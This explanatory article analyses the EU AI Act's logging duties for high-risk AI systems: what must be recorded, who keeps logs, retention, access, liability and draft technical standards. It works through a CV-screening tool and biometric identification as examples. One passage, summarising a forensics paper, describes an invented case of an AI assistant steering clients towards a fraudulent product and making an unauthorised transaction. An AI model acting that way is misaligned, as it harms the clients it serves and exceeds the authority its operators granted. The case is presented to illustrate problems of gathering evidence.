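# Logging duties in the EU AI Act and the comparison with aircraft flight recorders

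## What must a high-risk AI system record, and from when?

The EU AI Act requires certain AI systems to be able to record events automatically while they run. Commentators compare this to an aircraft's flight recorder because both leave a record that people can later use to work out what a machine was doing. *Chapter 13*, a practitioners' text, calls the relevant provision, Article 12, "the black box recorder".

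The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI according to risk. It bans some practices, such as social scoring. Among the systems it permits, those classed as "high-risk" face the strictest rules, including Article 12, and some others face lighter transparency duties.

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples including CV-sorting software, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. Lawyers often call these systems "stand-alone". Annex I lists EU product laws, and the high-risk category includes AI that serves as a safety component in a product covered by those laws, for instance in robot-assisted surgery.

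The Act divides the duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A software company that sells a CV-screening tool is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. An employer that builds such a tool for its own recruitment is both.

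Article 12 applies only to high-risk AI systems, so it does not require a spam filter to log anything. It also does not apply to a tool that works in an Annex III area but poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, although the tool's provider must document that assessment. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones.

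Article 12 also does not apply to general-purpose AI models as such. These models, which include the large language models behind chatbots, have their own chapter in the Act. A company that builds one into a high-risk system must meet the high-risk requirements. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through this case with a bank and found that the model's supplier owes the company only high-level documentation. The company can therefore probably log the model's inputs and outputs, but little about what happens in between.

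### The three paragraphs of Article 12

Article 12(1), as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The provider must build this capability into the system before selling it. Logs that staff fill in by hand, or that work only during testing, would not meet the requirement. The article does not define "event".

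Paragraph 2 sets out what the logs are for. The aim is "traceability", a word the Act uses without defining; in substance it means the ability to reconstruct from records how a system was functioning. The level of traceability must suit the system's intended purpose, and the system must be able to record events relevant for:

- identifying situations that may lead to a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or to a substantial modification of the system;
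- helping the provider with post-market monitoring, which is its continuing collection and review of data on how the system performs in use;
- letting the deployer monitor the system's operation, as Article 26(5) requires.

A "substantial modification" is a change after market entry that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, and that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements).

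Paragraph 2 does not list data fields, although secondary works do. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a design for software that searches for gaps in a company's compliance, treats six fields as mandatory: system identifier, timestamp, reference to the input, output, operator identifier and risk flags. A competent engineer would probably log most of these, but a provider does not break Article 12 merely because its CV-screening tool omits the operator identifier. The legal test is whether the system can record the events relevant to the three purposes, and the provider is the first to judge that. Two providers of similar tools may therefore log different things, and a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on the market, may later decide that one of them logged too little.

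Meeting the test does not guarantee a useful record either. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and still fail to support human oversight, which Article 14 requires separately. That seems right, because a column of timestamps and scores shows that a system ran, but a supervisor may learn nothing from it about whether a given score was sound.

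Paragraph 3 does fix a minimum, and it does so only for remote biometric identification: systems that identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Such a system must be able to record at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use;
- the reference database against which it checked the input data;
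- the input data for which the search led to a match;
- the identity of the people who took part in verifying the result.

The minimum record covers input data only if it produced a match. If the system fails to recognise someone who is in the database, the record shows only when the system was in use and which database it searched. It also need not include the software version or the strength of a match. However, paragraph 2 also applies to these systems and may require more.

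*Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), which concerns AI tools for human resources, applies the four items to every system in Annex III. This is a misreading, because paragraph 3 refers only to point 1(a) of the annex. A developer who followed the paper would look for a "reference database" and a "match" in a tool that ranks job applicants, which has neither.

### Must anyone switch the logging on?

Article 12 does not expressly require anyone to turn the logging function on. On a literal reading, a system that ships with a complete logging function disabled by default would still "technically allow" recording, as the article requires. The Act's preamble does not settle the matter, because the European Commission's *Recital 71* page uses the same phrase.

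Other articles narrow the gap. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* text, the provider's instructions for use must describe, "where relevant", the mechanisms that allow deployers to "properly collect, store and interpret the logs". Under Article 26(1), on the Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must take measures to ensure they use the system in accordance with those instructions, "pursuant to paragraphs 3 and 6". The cross-reference is clumsy, but paragraph 6 contains the duty to keep logs, so the drafters evidently had logging in mind. If the instructions tell the deployer to leave logging on, a deployer who turns it off is very likely in breach.

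The case is harder when a system's instructions do not say whether to enable logging. The duty in paragraph 6 covers logs that the system has "automatically generated", and a system with logging disabled generates none. Arguably, though, a duty to keep logs would be pointless if a default setting were enough to avoid it, and disabled logging does not help with post-market monitoring or the deployer's monitoring. The better reading therefore seems to be that logging must be enabled, but this is an inference, and the text does not settle the point.

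The Commission could close this gap in the guidelines that the Act requires on applying Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) reported in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 dealt only with which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance on the obligations would come later.

### What a CV-screening tool might log

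Recruitment tools illustrate how much paragraph 2 leaves for the provider to decide. Annex III covers systems that employers use to analyse and filter job applications and to evaluate candidates. In the typical design that Punzi and colleagues describe, the tool extracts information from each CV, converts it into numerical form, scores it against the job description and produces a ranked shortlist. A recruiter then makes the final decision from that shortlist.

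The events below are an illustration. No legal text prescribes them.

| Purpose in Article 12(2) | Events a CV-screening tool might log |
|---|---|
| Identifying risks and substantial modifications | A CV that the tool could not read, or could read only in part; a sudden shift in the distribution of scores; an alert that applicants from one language background are failing far more often than others; a replacement of the underlying language model; a change to the scoring instructions |
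| Post-market monitoring by the provider | The score and rank of each application, with the time and the software version; outages of the language model; cases in which recruiters corrected the extracted information |
| Monitoring by the deployer | The vacancy and settings for each run; who opened the shortlist; each case in which a recruiter rejected a high-ranked applicant or rescued a low-ranked one |

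Several of these follow suggestions in the literature. Punzi and colleagues list two signs of risk, the systematic rejection of candidates from certain linguistic backgrounds and unexpected shifts in rankings. They propose logging inputs, outputs and metadata, with automatic alerts when a fairness measure crosses a threshold. *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends recording input and output data, timestamps and changes that users make.

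Suppose an applicant sends a two-column CV, the tool misses the column with her last two jobs, and it ranks her 212th out of 240. The recruiter reads only the top thirty. If the tool logged only scores and ranks, she would look like a weak candidate in the record. If it also logged the extracted text, or a warning that part of the page was unreadable, the provider could find the fault and look for other applicants with the same layout. Article 12 does not expressly require either entry. The argument for logging them is that such a fault can unfairly shut people out of work, which makes it relevant to the first purpose.

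The alert about language backgrounds is hard to build because the tool can compare groups only if it has some data on who belongs to which. If that data is sensitive, such as ethnic origin, the law allows processing it only exceptionally. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, permits it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

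The provider of a face-recognition system has much less to decide, because the Act lists four things the system must at least be able to record. If police run recorded footage from a railway station against a watchlist, these are when the search began and ended, which watchlist it used, which images produced a match, and which officers verified the result.

### Logs and technical documentation

The Act also requires technical documentation, which some papers conflate with logs. Article 11 requires the provider to draw up this documentation before the system reaches the market, to demonstrate compliance, and, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes, to keep it up to date afterwards. It includes the system's general characteristics, its algorithms and data, and how the provider tested it. Article 18 requires the provider to retain it. The system itself generates logs during use. For the CV-screening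 tool, the documentation would explain how the tool computes a score, and the log would show what score it gave a particular application and when.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) attributes the duty to retain automatically generated logs to Article 18, and adds that the records must include model versions and dataset history. The Act's list of provider duties, reproduced in *Obligations of providers and deployers*, lists the Article 18 duty and the keeping of logs under Article 19 separately. A company that confuses the two duties could hold full documentation on model versions and training data but have no record of any individual decision.

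The two kinds of record depend on each other. To reconstruct an old decision, an investigator needs to know which version of the system made it and to have the documentation for that version. *ComplianceAtlas* counts logs without version information as a gap. Article 12 does not expressly require a link between the two kinds of record, but traceability would be hard to achieve without one.

### When the duty applies

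As of December 2026, the logging duties do not yet apply. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original dates, according to the law firm Cooley, were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July.

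Its recitals give two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would help providers comply were late, and the national authorities were set up late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026. By then the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

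The amendment did not change the wording of Article 12. The list of changes in the Official Journal goes from Article 11 to Article 17, and it also skips Articles 19 and 26, which govern the keeping of logs. Article 11 lets smaller companies use a simplified form for technical documentation, but this does not reduce their logging duties.

The European Union did change which systems Article 12 will reach:

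- AI in machinery, such as a safety component in an industrial robot, leaves its direct scope. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- For other regulated products, the Commission may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, Article 12 included, where product law already gives equivalent protection. It must adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027.
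- A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes AI that only assists users or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

Older systems may be exempt for much longer. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, a provider that has lawfully sold a single copy by then may go on selling the same type and model. A CV-screening tool that first reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 12 indefinitely, provided its design does not change significantly. It is uncertain how many updates a provider can make before they amount to a significant change, and for software that changes every few weeks, this may matter more than the date the Act starts to apply.

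Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This deadline appears in the paragraph on older systems, so the more natural reading is that a system new to the market in 2028 does not get extra time just because its buyer is a public authority. Cooley, however, presents 2030 as the new deadline for all systems intended for public authorities.

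## Who keeps the logs, for how long, and who may read them?

The AI Act divides the duty to keep logs between providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)), according to who controls the logs. The two provisions use nearly the same wording. Providers must keep automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", as quoted on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* page. Both provisions require logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

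Six months is a minimum, so a company may have to keep its logs for longer. If a tool's errors are typically discovered after a year, its provider would struggle to justify deleting the logs after six months. The Act gives no examples of appropriate periods and does not specify when the six months begin, although the natural starting point is when each log entry is created.

The European Commission's original proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), required logs to be kept for an appropriate period but set no number of months. The six-month minimum was added later. It also applies to public bodies, for which Article 26, as shown on the European Commission's page, sets no special period. National law on public records may require them to keep logs longer.

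Other laws can also require earlier deletion, as can the Act itself. Police generally need authorisation from a judge or a similar authority to use remote biometric identification to search recorded footage for a suspect. If the authority refuses, Article 26(10) requires them to stop and to delete the personal data linked to the search, presumably including any in the logs.

If EU financial services law regulates a financial institution's internal governance, the institution must keep the logs as part of the documentation that law requires. This rule applies regardless of what the AI system does. As worded, it requires a bank that screens CVs for its own vacancies with an AI system to keep those logs with its financial services documentation, even though recruitment is not a financial service.

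### What "control" means in practice

The Act does not define "control". The 2021 proposal tied a provider's control to its contract with the user or to the law, but the final text dropped that explanation. Much now depends on where the system runs. For a CV-screening tool, there are three common arrangements:

| Where the tool stores its logs | Who must keep them | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
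| On the provider's cloud | The provider, and also the employer if it can export or delete them | The employer cannot check a past ranking without the provider's help |
| On the employer's machines | The employer | The provider lacks data for monitoring and has no logs to give an authority |
| On both | Each keeps the part it controls | The two parts have different deletion dates, or no shared identifier links them |

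Agent Liability EU, an online guide to the Act, warns that a deployer cannot keep logs that the provider holds and does not share. The deployer probably does not breach Article 26(6), which covers only logs under its control, but it may breach Article 26(5), which requires it to monitor the system. An employer that buys a cloud tool would do well to settle access and deletion dates in the contract. The provider cannot avoid Article 19 by programming its service to erase the logs after thirty days, because setting the deletion schedule is a form of control.

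If the tool sends each CV to an outside language model, the model's supplier may also log the request, although it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the tool. Article 25(4) requires the tool's provider and the supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI* text, 2026). That agreement could cover logs, although Article 25(4) does not mention them.

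*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses another company's AI assistant, which starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm has the prompts and logs but cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test whether someone tampered with the training data. A regulator who arrives afterwards sees only inputs and outputs unless the firm and the provider cooperate. No standard procedure exists for the provider to disclose evidence.

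Control of the logs may also be of little use if nobody can find them. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these policies cover their AI systems or that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Providers need logs for post-market monitoring, which Article 72 requires throughout a system's lifetime. Deployers may supply data for this monitoring, but Article 72 does not require them to share their logs. Article 26(5) requires them to inform the provider only "where relevant". A provider whose tool runs on its customers' machines may therefore receive very little data unless the contract entitles it to more.

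The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. The amendment of July 2026 replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. According to the recitals, this lets providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. However, authorities may find different providers' monitoring data hard to compare.

Under Article 73, providers must also report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occur. According to the law firm Freshfields, an incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A hiring tool that systematically marked down one ethnic group could therefore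 qualify, though a single badly ranked CV rarely would.

The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives these deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- 15 days in general;
- 10 days if someone has died;
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report immediately once it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It may send an incomplete report first. Good logs make it much easier to establish the cause in time.

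The provider must then investigate. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, for example by retraining the model, the provider must first inform the authorities, but it does not need their permission. The law firm Latham & Watkins reads the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 as applying this duty to any such alteration during the investigation, which could include an ordinary software update.

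The bar on altering the system does not mention logs, so a provider that let routine log deletion continue during an investigation might not breach it. But the provider would probably breach its duty to cooperate with the authorities, and it would struggle to justify its retention period as appropriate.

It is unclear whether Articles 72 and 73 already apply. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, treats them as having applied to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed only parts of Chapter III, and these two articles are in Chapter IX. But the postponed parts include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that no system is high-risk yet.

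### Who may see the logs

Under Article 21(2), authorities can obtain logs from a provider on a "reasoned request", but only logs under the provider's control (activeMind.legal, *Article 21*). The Act has no equivalent provision for deployers, but Article 26(12) requires them to cooperate with the authorities. EU market surveillance law also gives authorities general powers to demand documents and data.

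Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights must request material through the market surveillance authority when they rely on the AI Act. Under the amended Article 77, that authority must obtain the material from the provider or deployer where necessary. The equality and other public bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems itself, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those in very large online platforms. It can order a company to keep all data needed to assess compliance, which would halt routine deletion. The amendment, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, lists this power as additional to those of an ordinary market surveillance authority, so national authorities probably cannot make the same order under the Act.

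The AI Act gives people affected by a decision no right to read the logs. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them so. Those people may complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. Article 86 entitles them to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the logging that could support an explanation becomes compulsory only in December 2027.

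Data protection law gives people more access. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an applicant can request a copy of her personal data, including a score or rank that the log links to her. In *Pankki S* (2023), a case about a bank's access logs, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer could learn when and why staff had consulted his data, but generally not which employees had.

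### Logs in court and fines

Logs can be important in compensation claims under the Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, personal injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or financial loss alone, so a rejected job applicant would normally have to rely on equality or data protection law.

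A patient injured by an AI system that controls insulin doses could use the directive. The Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests in its non-binding guide to record-keeping that such a system log each dose, the glucose levels before and after it, and any alerts. In a claim against the manufacturer, these entries could matter as follows:

- **Disclosure.** If the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
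- **Presumption of a defect.** The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence. It does the same if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm that occurred. The recitals give the example of a product without the logging function that the law requires.
- **Technical complexity.** If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

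The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions. It must disclose only evidence at its disposal, so having lawfully deleted the logs earlier presumably does not, on its own, breach that duty. The deletion could still hurt the patient, who must sue within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and the person responsible, and in most cases within ten years of the product reaching the market. It could also hurt the manufacturer, since the logs might have been its best evidence for rebutting a presumption. If the hospital holds the logs, the patient may have to obtain them under national procedural law, because the hospital is usually not a defendant under the directive.

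A company that breaches its log-keeping duties under the AI Act risks a fine under Article 99(4). EdLaw gives the ceiling as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A small provider with a turnover of €40 million would face at most €1.2 million. A higher ceiling of €35 million or 7% applies only to prohibited practices. A company that gives an authority misleading information, for instance by editing logs before handing them over, risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%.

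Article 99(4) does not list Articles 72 and 73, so the penalty for a provider's late incident report depends largely on national law. For companies that the AI Office supervises, the amendment extends the Article 99(4) ceiling on fines to breaches of any applicable provision.

### A rejection in January and a complaint in September

Suppose an employer uses a CV-screening tool that first reached the market in mid-December 2027, so the exemption for older systems does not apply. On 14 January 2028 the employer rejects an applicant whom the tool ranked 212th out of 240. She complains of discrimination on 18 September 2028, and nobody has raised a concern before then. The six-month minimum for keeping the January log entries had already ended in mid-July.

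| Record | Could the company have lawfully deleted it? |
|---|---|
| The employer's log of scores, ranks and recruiters' actions | Yes, if six months was an appropriate period and no other law required longer |
| The provider's log | Yes, on the same conditions, but its schedule may differ and a copy may survive |
| The provider's technical documentation | No, because Article 18 requires the provider to keep it for ten years after the tool reaches the market |

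The applicant could still ask for an explanation under Article 86, which sets no time limit. But without the logs, the employer could probably describe only how the tool ranks people in general.

Whether six months was appropriate may depend on the country. In Germany, a rejected applicant must normally assert a discrimination claim within two months and sue within another three, so six months covers most disputes. Her complaint would come too late for such a claim. In France, she has five years, so an employer that deletes its logs after six months may destroy the main evidence long before the deadline. The employer could reply that the Act ties the period to the system's "intended purpose", which is recruitment and not litigation. That reading is possible but fits poorly with the aim of tracing risks to fundamental rights.

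If she had complained in June, the employer would have known of the dispute while it still had the logs. AESIA's guide advises that companies may not destroy records involved in legal proceedings until someone authorises it. The AI Act has no such general rule, so the obligation would have to come from national law. Withholding information could also damage the employer's case, because the Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that refusing to give a rejected applicant any information can count towards a presumption of discrimination.

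### Should companies keep logs for longer?

The best argument for longer retention is that bias often becomes visible only across many decisions. If an employer screens 40 applicants a month and four belong to a particular minority, six months of logs cover only 24 such people, too few to distinguish a moderate bias from chance. AESIA recommends keeping records used to check for discrimination for as long as the check requires. The software company Flux Point Studios contrasts the six months for logs with the ten years for technical documentation. That documentation loses some of its value if investigators can study how a system worked but not what it decided.

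The GDPR, however, allows companies to keep personal data only for as long as they need it for a specific purpose, and the AI Act leaves that rule intact. The log of a CV-screening tool may contain the work history and scores of hundreds of applicants whom the employer never hired, and a detailed record of how its recruiters work. Most of those applicants will never complain, but a data breach would expose all their data. The employer can refuse a request for erasure during the six months when it is legally required to keep the log. After that, it needs another justification, such as a realistic prospect of legal claims.

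Records that nobody can alter make erasure harder still, and *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) notes that they conflict with the GDPR's erasure rules. The paper also describes the logs that the AI Act requires as "tamper-resistant", but Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not require tamper resistance.

A company can reduce the conflict by keeping different data for different periods. Flux Point Studios advises logging only what the Act's purposes require and replacing names with codes where possible. An employer might delete the CV text after six months but keep coded scores and software versions until the deadline for claims has passed. The coded data would still be personal data, so the GDPR would still apply. These records could reveal a pattern of low scores for a group if the employer may lawfully keep some data on group membership,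 but they would not reveal that the tool had missed half of one applicant's two-column CV.

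## What will the technical standards require?

The AI Act leaves the provider to decide which events a system should log and, beyond the six-month minimum, how long to keep the entries. Two technical standards would make those decisions more concrete, though both were still drafts in December 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems of any kind. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and ties logging to the AI Act.

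EU product law has relied on such standards since 1985. Legislators set the essential requirements, and private standards organisations work out the technical detail. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, the organisations draft it, and the Commission checks the result against the law. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. A system built to the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means it is legally assumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

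A provider might want this because Article 12 requires a CV-screening tool to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks, but doesn't specify those events. A standard can set out steps for choosing them, such as listing the ways the tool could harm someone, working out which events would reveal each harm, and recording those events. A provider that had followed the steps could point to the standard if an authority questioned its log. The authority could still find the log inadequate, but it would have to overcome the presumption of conformity.

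Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider may meet Article 12 in some other way. In the Commission's stricter 2021 proposal, Article 12 itself required logging capabilities to conform to recognised standards or "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission adopts. The final Act dropped that requirement, so standards now matter for logging only through the general rules that cover all the requirements for high-risk systems.

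Under Article 43, the provider of a biometric system may assess the system's conformity itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise an independent body must carry out the assessment. The provider of a CV-screening tool does its own assessment whether or not it has applied such standards or specifications.

### How the two drafts divide the work

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) traces the division between the two standards to the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which the international body ISO and the European body CEN avoid duplicating work. The international standard supplies the technical method, and the European one relates that method to the regulation and includes an annex that maps its clauses to the legal requirements.

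| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Logging in AI systems generally | Logging for the purposes of the AI Act |
| Choice of events | Triggers from operation, automated monitoring and human oversight | Events for each purpose in Article 12, chosen by hazard |
| Content of the log | Required and recommended information | Additional rules for remote biometric identification |
| Storage | Storage, and access for third parties, users and providers | Retention, log protection and privacy |

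The European draft lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a "normative reference", which means some or all of its content counts as a requirement of the European standard too. The draft also lists EN 18286, a standard on quality management, and prEN 18228, a draft on risk management. A provider that wants to follow the logging standard will therefore need all four documents.

### The international draft

The November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), sorts the triggers for logging by where they come from:

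- Operation covers software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes.
- Automated monitoring covers adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's intended domain, and model drift, in which a model's performance changes over time.
- Human oversight covers events such as manual interventions and audits.

These triggers would catch some failures of a CV-screening tool more easily than others. A crash on a file is a software error, but if the tool misses the second column of a CV, it may produce an ordinary-looking score and set off no trigger. The provider would have to build a check for that fault, such as one that compares the amount of text on the page with the amount extracted.

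How much the draft demands depends on its verbs. In a technical standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a company can ignore every "should" and still conform. The draft uses both, often on the same subject:

| Subject | Requirement ("shall") | Recommendation ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of events | Select the events to log on the basis of risk | Guide logging by clear objectives, such as safety or redress for users |
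| Time | Make timestamps as accurate and precise as the type of event calls for | Timestamp the entries, use a standard date format and keep entries in the order of events |
| Quality | Generate logs that accurately represent the events | Record entries so that they stay traceable, interpretable and intact |

The traceability clause recommends timestamps but does not require them, though it does require them to be suitably accurate. A log without a timestamp could therefore conform to the standard, unless the later clause on required information requires one. Article 12(3) would still require start and end times for remote biometric identification, because a standard cannot relax the Act.

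Some requirements are also heavily qualified. Logging functions must make it possible to trace connections between events, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. For the CV-screening tool, this might mean linking the text extracted from an application to its score and the recruiter's decision. A provider that considered this link unnecessary for managing risk would not have to create it.

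The provider would at least have to justify in its technical documentation, as applicable, its criteria for choosing events, the precision of timestamps, and any limits set because of storage capacity or privacy. It would also have to specify what happens if the logging system fails, for instance when its memory fills up. These requirements may be the most useful part of the draft for an authority, because an inspector who finds an event missing from the log could check whether the provider had considered it and why it was left out.

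ISO/IEC acknowledge in the draft's introduction that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. That is a good reason not to prescribe a fixed list of fields, but it also means the first version of a provider's log is likely to miss something. The vote on this draft closed in February 2026, and the final draft that followed may differ.

### How the European draft defines traceability

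CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, whose first part is prEN 18229-1, defines both "event" and "traceability", which the Act does not.

An event is a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. If a tool normally extracts an employment history from each CV but extracts none from one of them, the provider could log that absence as an event. According to *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, by the German electrotechnical association VDE, the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as in its performance or data, from changes in its users or environment.

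For the purposes of Article 12, traceability is the ability to reconstruct from the automatic logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". An authority or the provider must be able to verify from this account that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

In practice, this definition would require logs to identify which version was running, because they could hardly show that it was the right one otherwise. That would require a link between the logs and the technical documentation, which Article 12 leaves implicit.

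The definition is narrow in that it does not mention the deployer or the person affected, or require the log to show whether a particular output was sound. Under this definition alone, a system can be traceable even if its individual decisions are unexplained. For the applicant whom the tool ranked 212th, the log could confirm that the approved version was screening applications for an ordinary vacancy, as intended, without recording that half of her CV was missing. Other clauses may fill this gap, since the draft also covers events that help to analyse hazardous situations and events that help deployers to monitor the system.

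The draft's basic requirement also concerns only the technical capability to log, so it does not settle whether anyone must switch the logging on. The draft's clause on the instructions for use could help settle that.

### Traceability levels and irreversible harm

The most distinctive part of the European draft is a table of traceability levels. The provider must first determine how much traceability suits the system's intended purpose. It must then compare the hazardous situations it has identified with the characteristics in the table to find out which additional requirements apply.

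The first characteristic is whether the harm associated with any identified hazardous situation is irreversible. If it is, "log retention shall cover the period until the harm can be identified" and attributed. The free preview of the draft ends partway through this requirement, before it is clear what the harm must be attributed to. The rest of the table and the text of the clauses after it are available only in the paid version.

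Even this one row could matter a great deal, because it ties how long logs are kept to how long harm takes to surface. If an AI system that controls insulin doses gives a large overdose, the patient can suffer permanent brain injury, which doctors would usually notice within hours or days, although finding the cause may take longer. Doses that are slightly too low can damage the eyes or kidneys over years. A provider that has identified this slower harm would need to plan to keep logs for years, far longer than the Act's six months.

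The CV-screening tool is harder to classify. The draft defines harm to include interference with fundamental rights, which may be economic or psychological and counts even if the person is unaware of it. Discrimination in recruitment clearly fits, but it is debatable whether the harm is irreversible. A court can award compensation and the applicant can find another job, but nobody can rerun the original hiring process. A provider that wanted to keep logs for only a short time would call the harm reversible, although one that worried about claims might not.

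If the harm does count as irreversible, the provider must estimate when someone could identify it. The wording refers to when harm "can be" identified, so the period apparently ends once identification is possible, even if nobody has noticed the harm. The harm from a single unreadable CV might be identifiable within days if the tool issues a warning. Identifying a moderate bias against a small group might take more than a year of applications.

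The row is also limited to hazardous situations that the provider has identified, so it requires nothing for a danger missing from the risk analysis. A provider that never considered two-column CVs would have no reason to log unreadable columns or to keep the evidence for longer. The draft's clause on continually reassessing which events to log should help once complaints come in, but events that the system didn't log before then will still be missing.

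The presumption of conformity probably does not extend to the retention period either. The European Commission lists Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 as covered by its 2025 request to the standards bodies. The list omits Articles 19 and 26, which contain the duties to keep logs. The table would still be good evidence of an appropriate period. It could also help a provider justify longer retention under data protection law, though a technical standard cannot override that law.

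The draft is aimed mainly at providers. If the logs are stored on an employer's machines, the provider can build in enough storage and recommend a retention period in the instructions, but it cannot stop the employer from deleting the logs.

### Events for each legal purpose

The draft has separate clauses for the purposes in Article 12. They cover events that point to hazardous situations or potential substantial modifications, and events relevant to post-market monitoring or monitoring by the deployer. This structure would make it easier for an authority to see whether a provider had overlooked a purpose entirely.

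The draft standard leaves providers some discretion over what to log. According to its introduction, the draft sets requirements for how to determine which events to log. This method matters more than any list of events, and its results depend on the provider's own risk assessment, so two providers that follow the standard could still keep different logs.

The clauses on implementation cover storage and retention, log protection, coverage of the life cycle, and privacy. Log protection adds to the Act's own logging duties, but how much will depend on the final wording, because a rule that restricts who can edit a log is much weaker than one that requires every edit to be detectable.

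Remote biometric identification has its own section, with a clause for each of the four items listed in the Act. The draft defines "operational use" as a continuous period during which the system is active and performing identification. That period may last seconds when police search a database for one suspect's photograph. But if cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist from morning to evening, the whole day could count as one use, and an investigator would learn little about what happened at noon from its single start time and end time.

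The clause on the reference database could be equally important in practice. Police add and remove names from watchlists, so logging the title of a list is of limited use unless investigators can also recover what the list contained at the time of the search.

### The timetable

By December 2026, EN 18286, on quality management, was the only standard needed for logging that had been cited in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard does not cover logging itself, so a provider that follows it can benefit from a presumption of conformity for its quality management but not for its logs.

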